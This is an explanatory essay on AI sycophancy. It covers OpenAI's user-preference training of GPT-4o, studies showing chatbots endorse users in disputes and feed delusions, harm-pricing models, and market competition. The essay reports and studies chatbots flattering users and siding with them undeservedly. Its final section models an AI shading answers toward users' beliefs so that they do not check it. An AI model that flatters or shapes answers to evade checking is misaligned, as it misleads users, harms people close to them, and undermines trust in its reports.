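*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article that draws on other employees' accounts, reports that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to a training method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and the model learned from their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned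 that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

Executives may have believed that people came back to HH because it was better, so none of this establishes that they wanted a flattering chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further than the newspaper report it summarises by stating as fact that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. Attorneys general in eight states make a similar allegation in lawsuits filed in October 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the suits accuse OpenAI of engineering ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abusing that trust. OpenAI replied that it focuses on safety and has built strong protections for young users.

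An executive who wants engagement and one who mistakes it for quality will both choose HH, so motive matters less for predicting what a company will release than it may in court.

### Why a harm without a number loses

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their multitask result applies even to employees who don't dislike the unmeasured part.

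Suppose a product team has ten weeks before a launch. It can spend $g$ weeks making people return more often and $h$ weeks looking for harm, and finds both kinds of work equally tiring. The company can count return visits but not harm, so it pays a bonus of $b$ for each week's worth of growth. The team's benefit is

$$b\,g - C(g + h)$$

where $C$ is the cost of the effort. Moving a week from harm to growth adds $b$ to the team's pay and leaves the effort unchanged. A team that cares only about pay and effort will therefore spend no time at all on harm, however small the bonus is. Without the bonus, it has no reason to prefer either task and will divide its time as the company asks, at least for as much work as it is willing to do on a fixed salary.

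Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should reward a measurable task less strongly when it competes with an important task that is hard to measure. In the extreme case, the best bonus is zero. Schools face the same problem when they pay teachers by test scores, because teachers who spend more time on the test have less time to teach curiosity or good manners.

Real teams also have consciences and reputations, so they won't ignore harm completely. But growth can be rewarded without a cash bonus. Schechner and colleagues reported that OpenAI displayed GPT-4o's contribution to daily users on internal dashboards and promoted it to staff at company meetings. At OpenAI, giving more weight to exchanges that users liked both raised the growth figures and caused the flattery, so even a team with unlimited time would have had to give up some growth to reduce the flattery.

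A similar bias can affect the launch decision. In the invented example of the two chatbots, the agreeable version earned 2 dollars more per user per year and did 4 dollars more harm. If the extra harm exists only when the testers are right, launching loses society a net 2 dollars per user per year in that case and gains it 2 dollars otherwise. Launching is then an expected net loss for society whenever the testers are more likely right than wrong. A team that leaves the harm out because it has no figure for it decides as if the testers were certainly wrong.

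The team could also wait a week and run a proper test. If the test settled the question, waiting would give up a week's benefit when the testers are wrong and avoid the whole loss when they are right. How large that loss is depends on how long the harm would otherwise go unnoticed:

| If the testers are right, the company would otherwise withdraw the model after | Waiting a week is worthwhile if their chance of being right is above |
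|---|---|
| Four days | 64% |
| One year | 2% |

Launching a model and watching for complaints is a reasonable way to catch obvious faults, as it did with HH. But it tends to miss subtle faults, such as advice that leaves a man a little less willing to apologise, because nobody complains about them, so the model stays in use.

### A score for sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for volunteers, and release notes that list known limitations. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* announced that training feedback would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, a measure that still leaves out everyone but the user.

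OpenAI did add a measure of sycophancy for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety testing document released with the model in August 2025, reports that OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test prompts, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the version that reasons before it answers scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

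These large improvements suggest that a developer can substantially reduce sycophancy once it measures it. But the A/B figures are relative, and OpenAI did not publish how common sycophancy had been or what score would have stopped the launch. The figures also come from a random sample of all answers, including many where flattery is unlikely. Sycophancy is especially common in relationship advice, as Anthropic found for Claude, so the average could be good even if the result for the man and his partner is poor.

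### The return of GPT-4o, and of user signals

OpenAI planned to withdraw GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The users' complaints deserve some weight, since people can want warmth without wanting false agreement. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a clinical psychologist said that some isolated users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. Still, OpenAI learned from the protest that it could lose customers by releasing a less agreeable model, and the people who gained from the change, such as users' partners, had no reason to contact the company.

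By October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5%. Altman followed with a "code red" on 1 December, delaying work on AI agents and advertising to focus on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

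Schechner and colleagues reported that his memo called for "better use of user signals" and gave the top of the LM Arena ranking as an example goal. This goal was awkward because the Meta study found that LM Arena's visitors liked undeserved agreement. A model tuned to win there could learn to agree with users undeservedly, a habit OpenAI had spent the summer training out.

OpenAI says it can use the signals without repeating the mistake. It told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. This is possible in principle, because a penalty for sycophancy can offset the effect of the ratings, but outsiders can't check the balance without knowing how OpenAI weights each signal. It is also unclear how much the memo changed any particular model's training. Executives overruled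 some employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, but those employees wanted time to improve it and are not known to have raised sycophancy.

User feedback did shape the later models more broadly. OpenAI (2026) wrote that requests from GPT-4o's admirers had directly influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth. In its notes on GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI also credited user feedback for changes in tone and conversational flow. OpenAI did not specify in either statement whether it used the feedback as a reward in training or only to inform its designers. The difference matters because a designer who reads a request for more warmth can add warmth without adding agreement, while a reward model may not distinguish between the two.

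OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with an extension until 3 April for some business and education customers. It said it did so because the newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put that share at about 100,000 people, some of whom tried to rebuild the model through OpenAI's service for software developers. The share probably understates how much people liked GPT-4o, since free users had not been able to choose it since August. OpenAI did not mention sycophancy as a reason, but a usage metric had again helped decide which model people got, this time in favor of removing a sycophantic one.

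### What newer system cards measure

Later system cards cover users in distress more closely. For GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 0.992 out of 1 on emotional reliance, up from 0.952 for the previous version. It also checked the model's live trials for an increase in bad answers about self-harm and found none. This second check measures harm in the same experiments that measure what users like, which the April 2025 process did not do.

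Sycophancy has become less prominent in OpenAI's system cards. The safety chapter of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on disallowed content, images and mental-health conversations, but none devoted to sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long, difficult conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with safety policy, and Astra improved on its predecessor in all three areas. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, so the company now blocks some uses of a model over its behaviour. The alignment results it published mostly concern whether the model evades restrictions or misreports its work.

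These tests cover rarer and more serious harms than flattery, and a company may reasonably put them first. But an answer that tells a man his partner ignored his needs does not encourage self-harm, make him dependent on the chatbot or break a restriction, so a model that gives such answers could pass all of these tests and still win the A/B test.

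## What agreeable AI costs users and other people

Agreeable answers can harm users, such as the man in the quarrel; people close to them, such as his partner; and the public. The best evidence is on how these answers change users' attitudes toward other people. Researchers know less about how months of use affect the users themselves, and very little about effects on the public.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

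Cheng and colleagues gave 11 chatbots 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit. Another model judged whether each reply endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do. The researchers report in *Science* that the chatbots endorsed the asker's actions or plans "49% more often than humans".

That difference is in percentage points, not relative terms. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the chatbots did so 87% of the time on average, with a range from 77% to 94%. The chatbots therefore endorsed it more than twice as often as people did.

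These rates leave out replies that took no explicit side, which were the majority. Counting every reply gives a fuller picture:

| Share of all replies | People | Average of 11 chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorse the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly object to it | 19% | 3% |
| Take no explicit side | 68% | 72% |

The chatbots still endorsed the asker about twice as often as people did, although two of the 11 did so no more often than people. The gap in criticism was bigger, with people objecting to about one asker in five and the chatbots to about one in thirty.

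The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. They picked only posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of them. Reddit's verdicts reflect its users' tastes, but judgements from paid online workers led to similar results. The tests date from March to August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

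### What a single conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either sided with them or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat.

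| Effect of agreeable rather than critical replies, in points on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
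| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use. There, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had read agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read critical ones.

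A warmer tone did not change these judgements, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person. Labels reminding users that they are talking to a machine will therefore probably not protect their partners.

The main weakness is that the live chat experiment compared only two chatbots, one instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Without a neutral chatbot or a group that used no chatbot, the experiment can't separate the stubbornness that agreement may cause from the remorse that criticism may cause. Cheng and colleagues explain the lack of a neutral chatbot by saying that people often read neutral replies as approval.

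Later work suggests that the criticism may account for part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, users of the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of the neutral one. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a user can become surer of being right without blaming their partner more. But it suggests that making a chatbot merely neutral would help partners less than the figures in the table imply.

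It is also unclear how many people in the live chat should have apologised. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have had a point, and they did not ask the other side. They measured what participants intended to do but did not check later whether anyone reconciled.

People often act on a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Of these people, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The figure was still 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. But in an experiment cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified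 badly.

### Weeks of conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth used no chatbot. The researchers picked topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

At the end of the study, users of the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people, mood or intellectual humility. Users of the agreeable chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain much of their lower satisfaction. The chatbot may have raised the standard by which they judged human company. If so, it also harms their friends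 and partners, who are held to that higher standard.

The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so its data can't show how satisfaction would have changed from week to week without AI.

Dependence is a separate risk. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users of the relationship-seeking versions also became increasingly sad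 about conversations ending, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

A company that tested these versions for one day would have overestimated their lasting advantage almost threefold. The trial also weakens the case for using retention to measure quality, because people can grow more attached to something they enjoy less. But Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth and interest in the user, which are different from agreement.

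In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels on each measure.

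But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led to heavier chatbot use instead of the reverse. On average, participants also became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the study had no group that used no chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays. By contrast, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier work in which 89 people used a chatbot socially for at least ten minutes a day and came to like human company more.

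### Delusions and suicide

The most serious reports involve people who were already unwell or became so while using a chatbot. Someone who believes aircraft are following him may tell a chatbot, which treats the idea as plausible and asks for details, and each reply gives him more reason to believe it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

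OpenAI points out that estimates of rare conditions are fragile. Suppose 0.03% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and about two thirds of those flags would be false alarms. The detector could also miss people who hide their distress.

Even exact figures would not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises, because people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use chatbots too, and perhaps use them more when they are in trouble. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of ChatGPT, or none. If a sign of crisis appears in 0.07% of users, a test would need a little over two million people per version to reliably detect a 10% relative difference. No university could recruit that many people, but OpenAI is well placed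 to run the comparison through its A/B tests because it has many times that number of users.

A chatbot can also worsen a crisis it didn't start, so the quality of its answers matters either way. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, and an October update did so in 92%. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so failures would be rarer in ordinary use. It estimated that the update cut bad answers in ordinary use by 65%, but gave neither the old rate nor the new one. It also didn't report what happened to the users afterwards. Lawsuits may reveal some individual histories, but not how common such cases are.

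### Lost skill and costs to the public

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) describe slower harms in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use *alignment myopia* to mean training AI on what people prefer in the moment while neglecting what happens to them and to society over time. They review evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self, and in each area they find that ratings capture immediate benefits but miss possible later harms.

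Lost skill is one way agreeable AI can harm users. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who were more productive at first with AI but gradually lost expertise. Students who use AI to get past a gap in their knowledge can feel competent without having learned much, and they may rate the tool highly because they finished the assignment.

Agreeableness probably has little to do with this loss of skill. A chatbot that writes a student's essay and then criticises it honestly still deprives her of the practice. A charge on sycophancy would not reduce that harm. A charge on all lost skill would have to allow for skills that people are happy to give up, as most people are with long division.

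The public costs are more speculative. People who work something out often share what they learn, for instance by answering questions online, and may share less if they get their answers privately from AI. Writing and ideas may become more alike. People who get used to conversations without disagreement or compromise may expect less give and take from one another. Denton and colleagues describe some of these effects as researchers' speculation and don't claim that training on approval is the only cause.

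Harm from agreeable AI rarely influences training because it is hard to trace and slow to measure. Many other things also affect users' lives, so it is difficult to attribute a change to one behaviour of one model. Studies that follow people over time usually produce results after the developer has finished the model. Social media companies tried to look further ahead by optimising for long-term retention instead of clicks, but this can also reward compulsive use.

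### Rival measures of sycophancy

How much sycophancy researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. In Anthropic's 2026 analysis, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, an older Claude model endorsed the asker in 79% of the replies that took an explicit side, but in only 18% of all replies. GPT-5 scored about two thirds lower than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own sycophancy test, yet Cheng and colleagues found that both models endorsed askers in 91% of replies that took a side. The prompts and model versions differed, so all the figures may be correct. But a regulator who wanted to charge for sycophancy would have to choose one definition, and developers would then train their models to do well on it.

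Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five common ways of measuring it:

- telling the model who the user is and checking whether its answer shifts
- asking "Are you sure?"
- putting misleading words into the question
- pairing a picture with a false description
- having another model judge the answers

One review found that none of the studies it covered measured how people perceive AI sycophancy, although the word "sycophancy" implies an effort to please someone. The review suggests calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have asked people how they perceive it.

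In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The resulting scale has eight statements that measure uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Readers who noticed more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less and found it less useful, while those who noticed more excitement trusted it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no connection with trust, but it made the chatbot seem more empathetic.

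A developer who follows users' reactions would therefore probably remove the fawning and keep the agreement. Users' different reactions to the two may also explain why the public turned against GPT-4o in April 2025, when it was calling people geniuses, but complained less about quieter forms of agreement. But the agreement matters more to the man's partner than the flattery does.

The scale also works with AI raters, which makes it cheap to use, but AI raters may exaggerate differences. On a 5-point scale, human readers rated a highly sycophantic chatbot only 0.4 points higher for excitement than a less sycophantic one, while GPT-4 rated it 2.2 points higher. A developer who relied on AI ratings could report a large improvement that people would barely notice.

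Asking people to spot flattery has limits too. Rehani and colleagues' readers judged other people's conversations, and flattery is easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else. In written comments that Cheng and colleagues collected, 7% of people who had received agreeable replies described the AI as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those who had received critical replies.

### Putting a price on the harm

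To charge a developer for harm, someone has to express it in money. For quarrels, the harm per user and year could be written as

$$H = n \times p \times \Delta \times v$$

Here $n$ is the number of conversations about conflicts, $p$ is the share in which the chatbot agrees when it should not, $\Delta$ is how much such an answer, compared with a candid one, raises the chance of a longer quarrel, and $v$ is the harm a longer quarrel does to everyone involved. Some figures exist for $n$ and $p$. Relationships account for 12% of the conversations in which people ask Claude for guidance, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, and Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of those relationship conversations.

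| Quantity | Invented value | Closest real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about conflicts, $n$ | 10 | 12% of guidance conversations, with no count per user |
| Share with undeserved agreement, $p$ | 25% | 25% of Claude's relationship conversations |
| Added chance of a longer quarrel, $\Delta$ | 4 percentage points | None, only a drop of 0.49 points in willingness to repair |
| Cost of a longer quarrel, $v$ | 50 dollars | None |

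These values give 5 dollars of harm per user per year. If a candid version agreed undeservedly in only 5% of conversations, its harm would be 1 dollar. These are the amounts in the earlier invented example, where society was better off with the candid version even though the agreeable one earned 2 dollars more. But that result depends on $\Delta$, which nobody has measured. If $\Delta$ is 1 percentage point instead of 4, the extra harm from the agreeable version falls from 4 dollars to 1, which is less than its extra earnings, and society is better off with the agreeable version.

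Researchers could measure this harm by randomly assigning people an agreeable or a candid chatbot for several months, then asking them and their partners how their quarrels ended. None of the trials described here asked the partners. Partners could also say how much they would pay to avoid a longer quarrel, which is a rough but common way to value things that have no market price. Users would give less reliable figures, because they may not know that the advice made things worse.

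Rare disasters need a separate estimate because a trial with a few thousand people could never detect them, and they could make up a large part of the cost. US regulators generally value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars. If an agreeable chatbot caused one extra death a year for every 10 million users, that alone would add more than a dollar to the cost per user, as much as all the harm of the candid version in the example.

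The benefits of chatbot advice should be counted too. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared chatbots' advice with the most popular answers on Reddit and ranked the chatbots higher overall, for both effectiveness and warmth. Some people told Claude that they could not afford professional help. But a candid chatbot offers most of the same access to advice, so these benefits give little reason to prefer an agreeable one.

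Agreeable chatbots do give users more comfort. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, users rated an agreeable chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support, though not for practical advice. When 500 people tried unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best. This comfort may well fade, since Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being from AI advice, but it has some value even if it is gone by the next day. The developer's earnings already reflect part of this value, so an estimate that added all of it to those earnings would count that part twice.

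Candid answers can also do harm. If the man's partner had been abusing him, a chatbot that urged him to see her side and apologise could keep him in danger, and the right response would be to take his side. A fair estimate would subtract the harm candid answers do in such cases, which requires knowing how often the user is the one who was wronged.

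## Whether competition rewards flattery

A developer that makes its chatbot more candid may lose customers to a rival that does not. Suppose two companies share a market equally, and each can sell either a candid or an agreeable chatbot.

| The company's yearly profit, in millions of dollars (invented) | Rival is candid | Rival is agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Company is candid | 10 | 8 |
| Company is agreeable | 12 | 10 |

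Whatever the rival does, the company earns 2 million more with the agreeable chatbot. Both companies therefore sell it, and each makes the same 10 million it would have made if both had sold a candid one. Users get more comfort, but their quarrels with their partners last longer. A company that worries about the partners can't do much alone, because the customers it loses will get flattery from the rival.

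This argument assumes that the seller does not bear the harm to other people, which is mostly true unless a court or regulator steps in. It also assumes that customers prefer the more agreeable product, which some evidence supports. In the *Science* experiments, people trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. In the three-way choice that Ibrahim and colleagues offered, most people chose the agreeable version, regardless of what they had talked about or which version they had tried first. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

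But 45% chose the neutral or the challenging version, which is enough customers for a candid competitor. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found a similar split on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. Many users were annoyed by the praise. Some tested for it by giving ChatGPT bad business ideas or by asking Claude or Gemini the same question. Others wanted the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Users who notice flattery might therefore move to candid products, while those who most need a second opinion stay with agreeable ones.

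### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The most direct test of the market argument comes from two economists. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each of them ten out of 30 decisions. Participants decided, for example, how much of 3 dollars to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a fund, or how much tax a household owed. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they made the final decision under one of three conditions, which changed at random from task to task:

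- no chat
- a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, set up to behave like ChatGPT
- a chat of the same length with a more sycophantic chatbot, which had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning

If flattery drives people to extremes, those who lean toward sending a lot and those who lean toward sending little should be further apart after a chat. The researchers therefore measured the gap between the two groups' average choices in standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary).

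| Compared with no chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in choices of people leaning toward more | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change in choices of people leaning toward less | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Without a chat, the two groups were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, closed roughly a fifth of that gap, while the more sycophantic chatbot left it about the same.

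Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them think of this danger. The estimated gap instead shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten tasks individually gave even weak statistical evidence of this. One task, about the price of two bags of coffee, showed some sign of a wider gap.

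The likely reason is that the chatbot also told people things they didn't know. On tasks with a right answer, people were more accurate after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and the groups moved closer together in conversations with more facts and more opposing arguments. Users may also discount praise they have learned to expect. Someone who expects six arguments in ten to support his side can learn something when only four do. This would explain why people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than less frequent users, and why a chatbot that flattered more than usual helped less.

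However, a smaller gap is not always an improvement. If generous people send the stranger a little less and stingy people send a little more, the gap narrows, but strangers as a group may receive no more than before. Only a minority of the tasks had a right answer to judge the change against.

### The amount of flattery users like

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again. On a 5-point scale, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Half of the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, and participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. These results suggest that a developer would attract more customers with a more capable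 model than with a more flattering one.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. None was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot, and one-sidedness has not trended upward since 2024.

These results are evidence against an endless race in which each company has to flatter more than the last. In the example of the two companies, making a chatbot more agreeable always wins customers, but in this experiment going beyond today's level lost a few. The experiment did not include a chatbot less agreeable than the ordinary one, so it can't show whether today's level is harmless or whether a more candid chatbot would have helped people more. There is slight evidence that it would have, since people moved further from their first leaning when the chatbot raised more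 objections. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the amount of validation that users like best.

The amount users like best can still be too much for everyone else. Let $s$ be how agreeable a chatbot is, and suppose that its yearly earnings per user, $E$, and the harm it does, $H$, are as follows in dollars (the numbers are again invented):

$$E(s) = 12 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s-4)^2, \qquad H(s) = s$$

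Earnings peak at $s = 4$, so no company has a reason to go higher, but earnings minus harm peak at $s = 3$. Moving from 4 to 3 would cost the developer 50 cents and prevent a dollar of harm, but a developer that bears none of the harm will stay at 4. A survey of this market would find no demand for more flattery and no trend toward it, even though flattery would be above the level that maximizes earnings minus harm.

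The first half step down from the peak, towards candour, costs the developer 12.5 cents and prevents 50 cents of harm. If the developer bore a share $c$ of the harm, it would choose $s = 4 - c$, so even a small charge would have some effect. This is more encouraging than the choice between two fixed versions of a chatbot, where a charge for less than half of the harm changed nothing. Which case is closer to reality depends on how finely developers can adjust agreeableness, and the history of GPT-4o suggests they don't yet do it very precisely.

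### Fitting the experiments together

Conlon and Schwardmann asked a different question from the team that published in *Science*, though the two sets of results seem hard to reconcile. The *Science* team found that agreeable chatbots made people more stubborn and were also more popular.

| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Cheng and colleagues, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mostly money, forecasts and games | A real conflict from the participant's life |
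| Comparison | An ordinary chatbot with none, and with a more sycophantic one | An agreeable chatbot with a critical one |
| Outcome | The final decision | Belief in being right and willingness to repair the conflict |
| More popular chatbot | The ordinary one | The agreeable one |

The popularity results are compatible if people prefer something between steady criticism and gushing support. The results on judgement also match in one respect, since extra agreement left people closer to their initial judgements in both studies. Only Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment can show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

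The subject probably matters too. Few people take much pride in their estimate of a stranger's tax bill, so they can easily accept a correction. Someone who has quarrelled with their partner has more at stake, and no fact from the chatbot would settle who was right. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage on subjects tied to people's identity, and they mention conflicts and politics as possible examples. Their participants were less inclined to ask the chatbot for help with moral decisions than with other decisions. That is mildly reassuring, although plenty of people do ask chatbots about their relationships.

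Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to demand over months. People might tire of praise or come to depend on it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, users of both the agreeable and the neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood, and the feeling grew faster with the agreeable one. This happened even though the agreeable chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. A chatbot with memory could strengthen the effect.

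A company that earns more from people who talk more will care about its heaviest users, but Conlon and Schwardmann's four-minute chats about savings also reveal little about them. Their frequent users are people who use AI at least once a week, which includes both someone who looks up recipes and someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers some of the heaviest users, whose conversations had fed delusions. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of its messages to them, for instance by telling one that an idea was worth billions. These logs can't show how common such users are or whether the praise made them ill.

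### Flattery as a way to avoid being checked

Companies also compete on accuracy, and this can lead to flattery even if users get no pleasure from agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how. Cheng and Reshidi are economists who had no part in the *Science* experiments.

In their model, a company advertises how accurate its AI is, perhaps with a score in mathematics. A user asks about something else, such as a diet, and doesn't know whether the AI is equally good there. The company wants her to think so. An honest estimate combines what she already believes with the evidence the AI has found:

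$$\text{estimate} = \text{belief} + \beta \times (\text{evidence} - \text{belief})$$

Here $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more reliable AI, because its evidence deserves more weight. Suppose she expects to lose 2 kilos on the diet and the evidence points to 12. With the advertised $\beta$ of 0.97, the honest answer is 11.7 kilos. If the AI is less reliable on diets and its $\beta$ is only 0.3, the honest answer is 5 kilos.

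A reliable AI thus gives bolder answers, and a weak one can seem reliable by exaggerating. Under Cheng and Reshidi's formula, the company's best answer is 7.4 kilos if the user never checks. If she checks a quarter of all answers, regardless of what they are, exaggeration becomes riskier because a check may expose it, and the best answer falls to 5.6, though it never falls to 5.

People tend to check answers that surprise them, though, and accept those that match what they already believed. The company therefore gains by shading answers toward the user's belief. In one numerical example, the chance that a user checks an answer rises from zero when it is unsurprising to about a quarter when it is very surprising. The company's best policy in that example is to move about 85% of the AI's answers closer to the user's belief than the evidence warrants, and to exaggerate only the most surprising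 ones.

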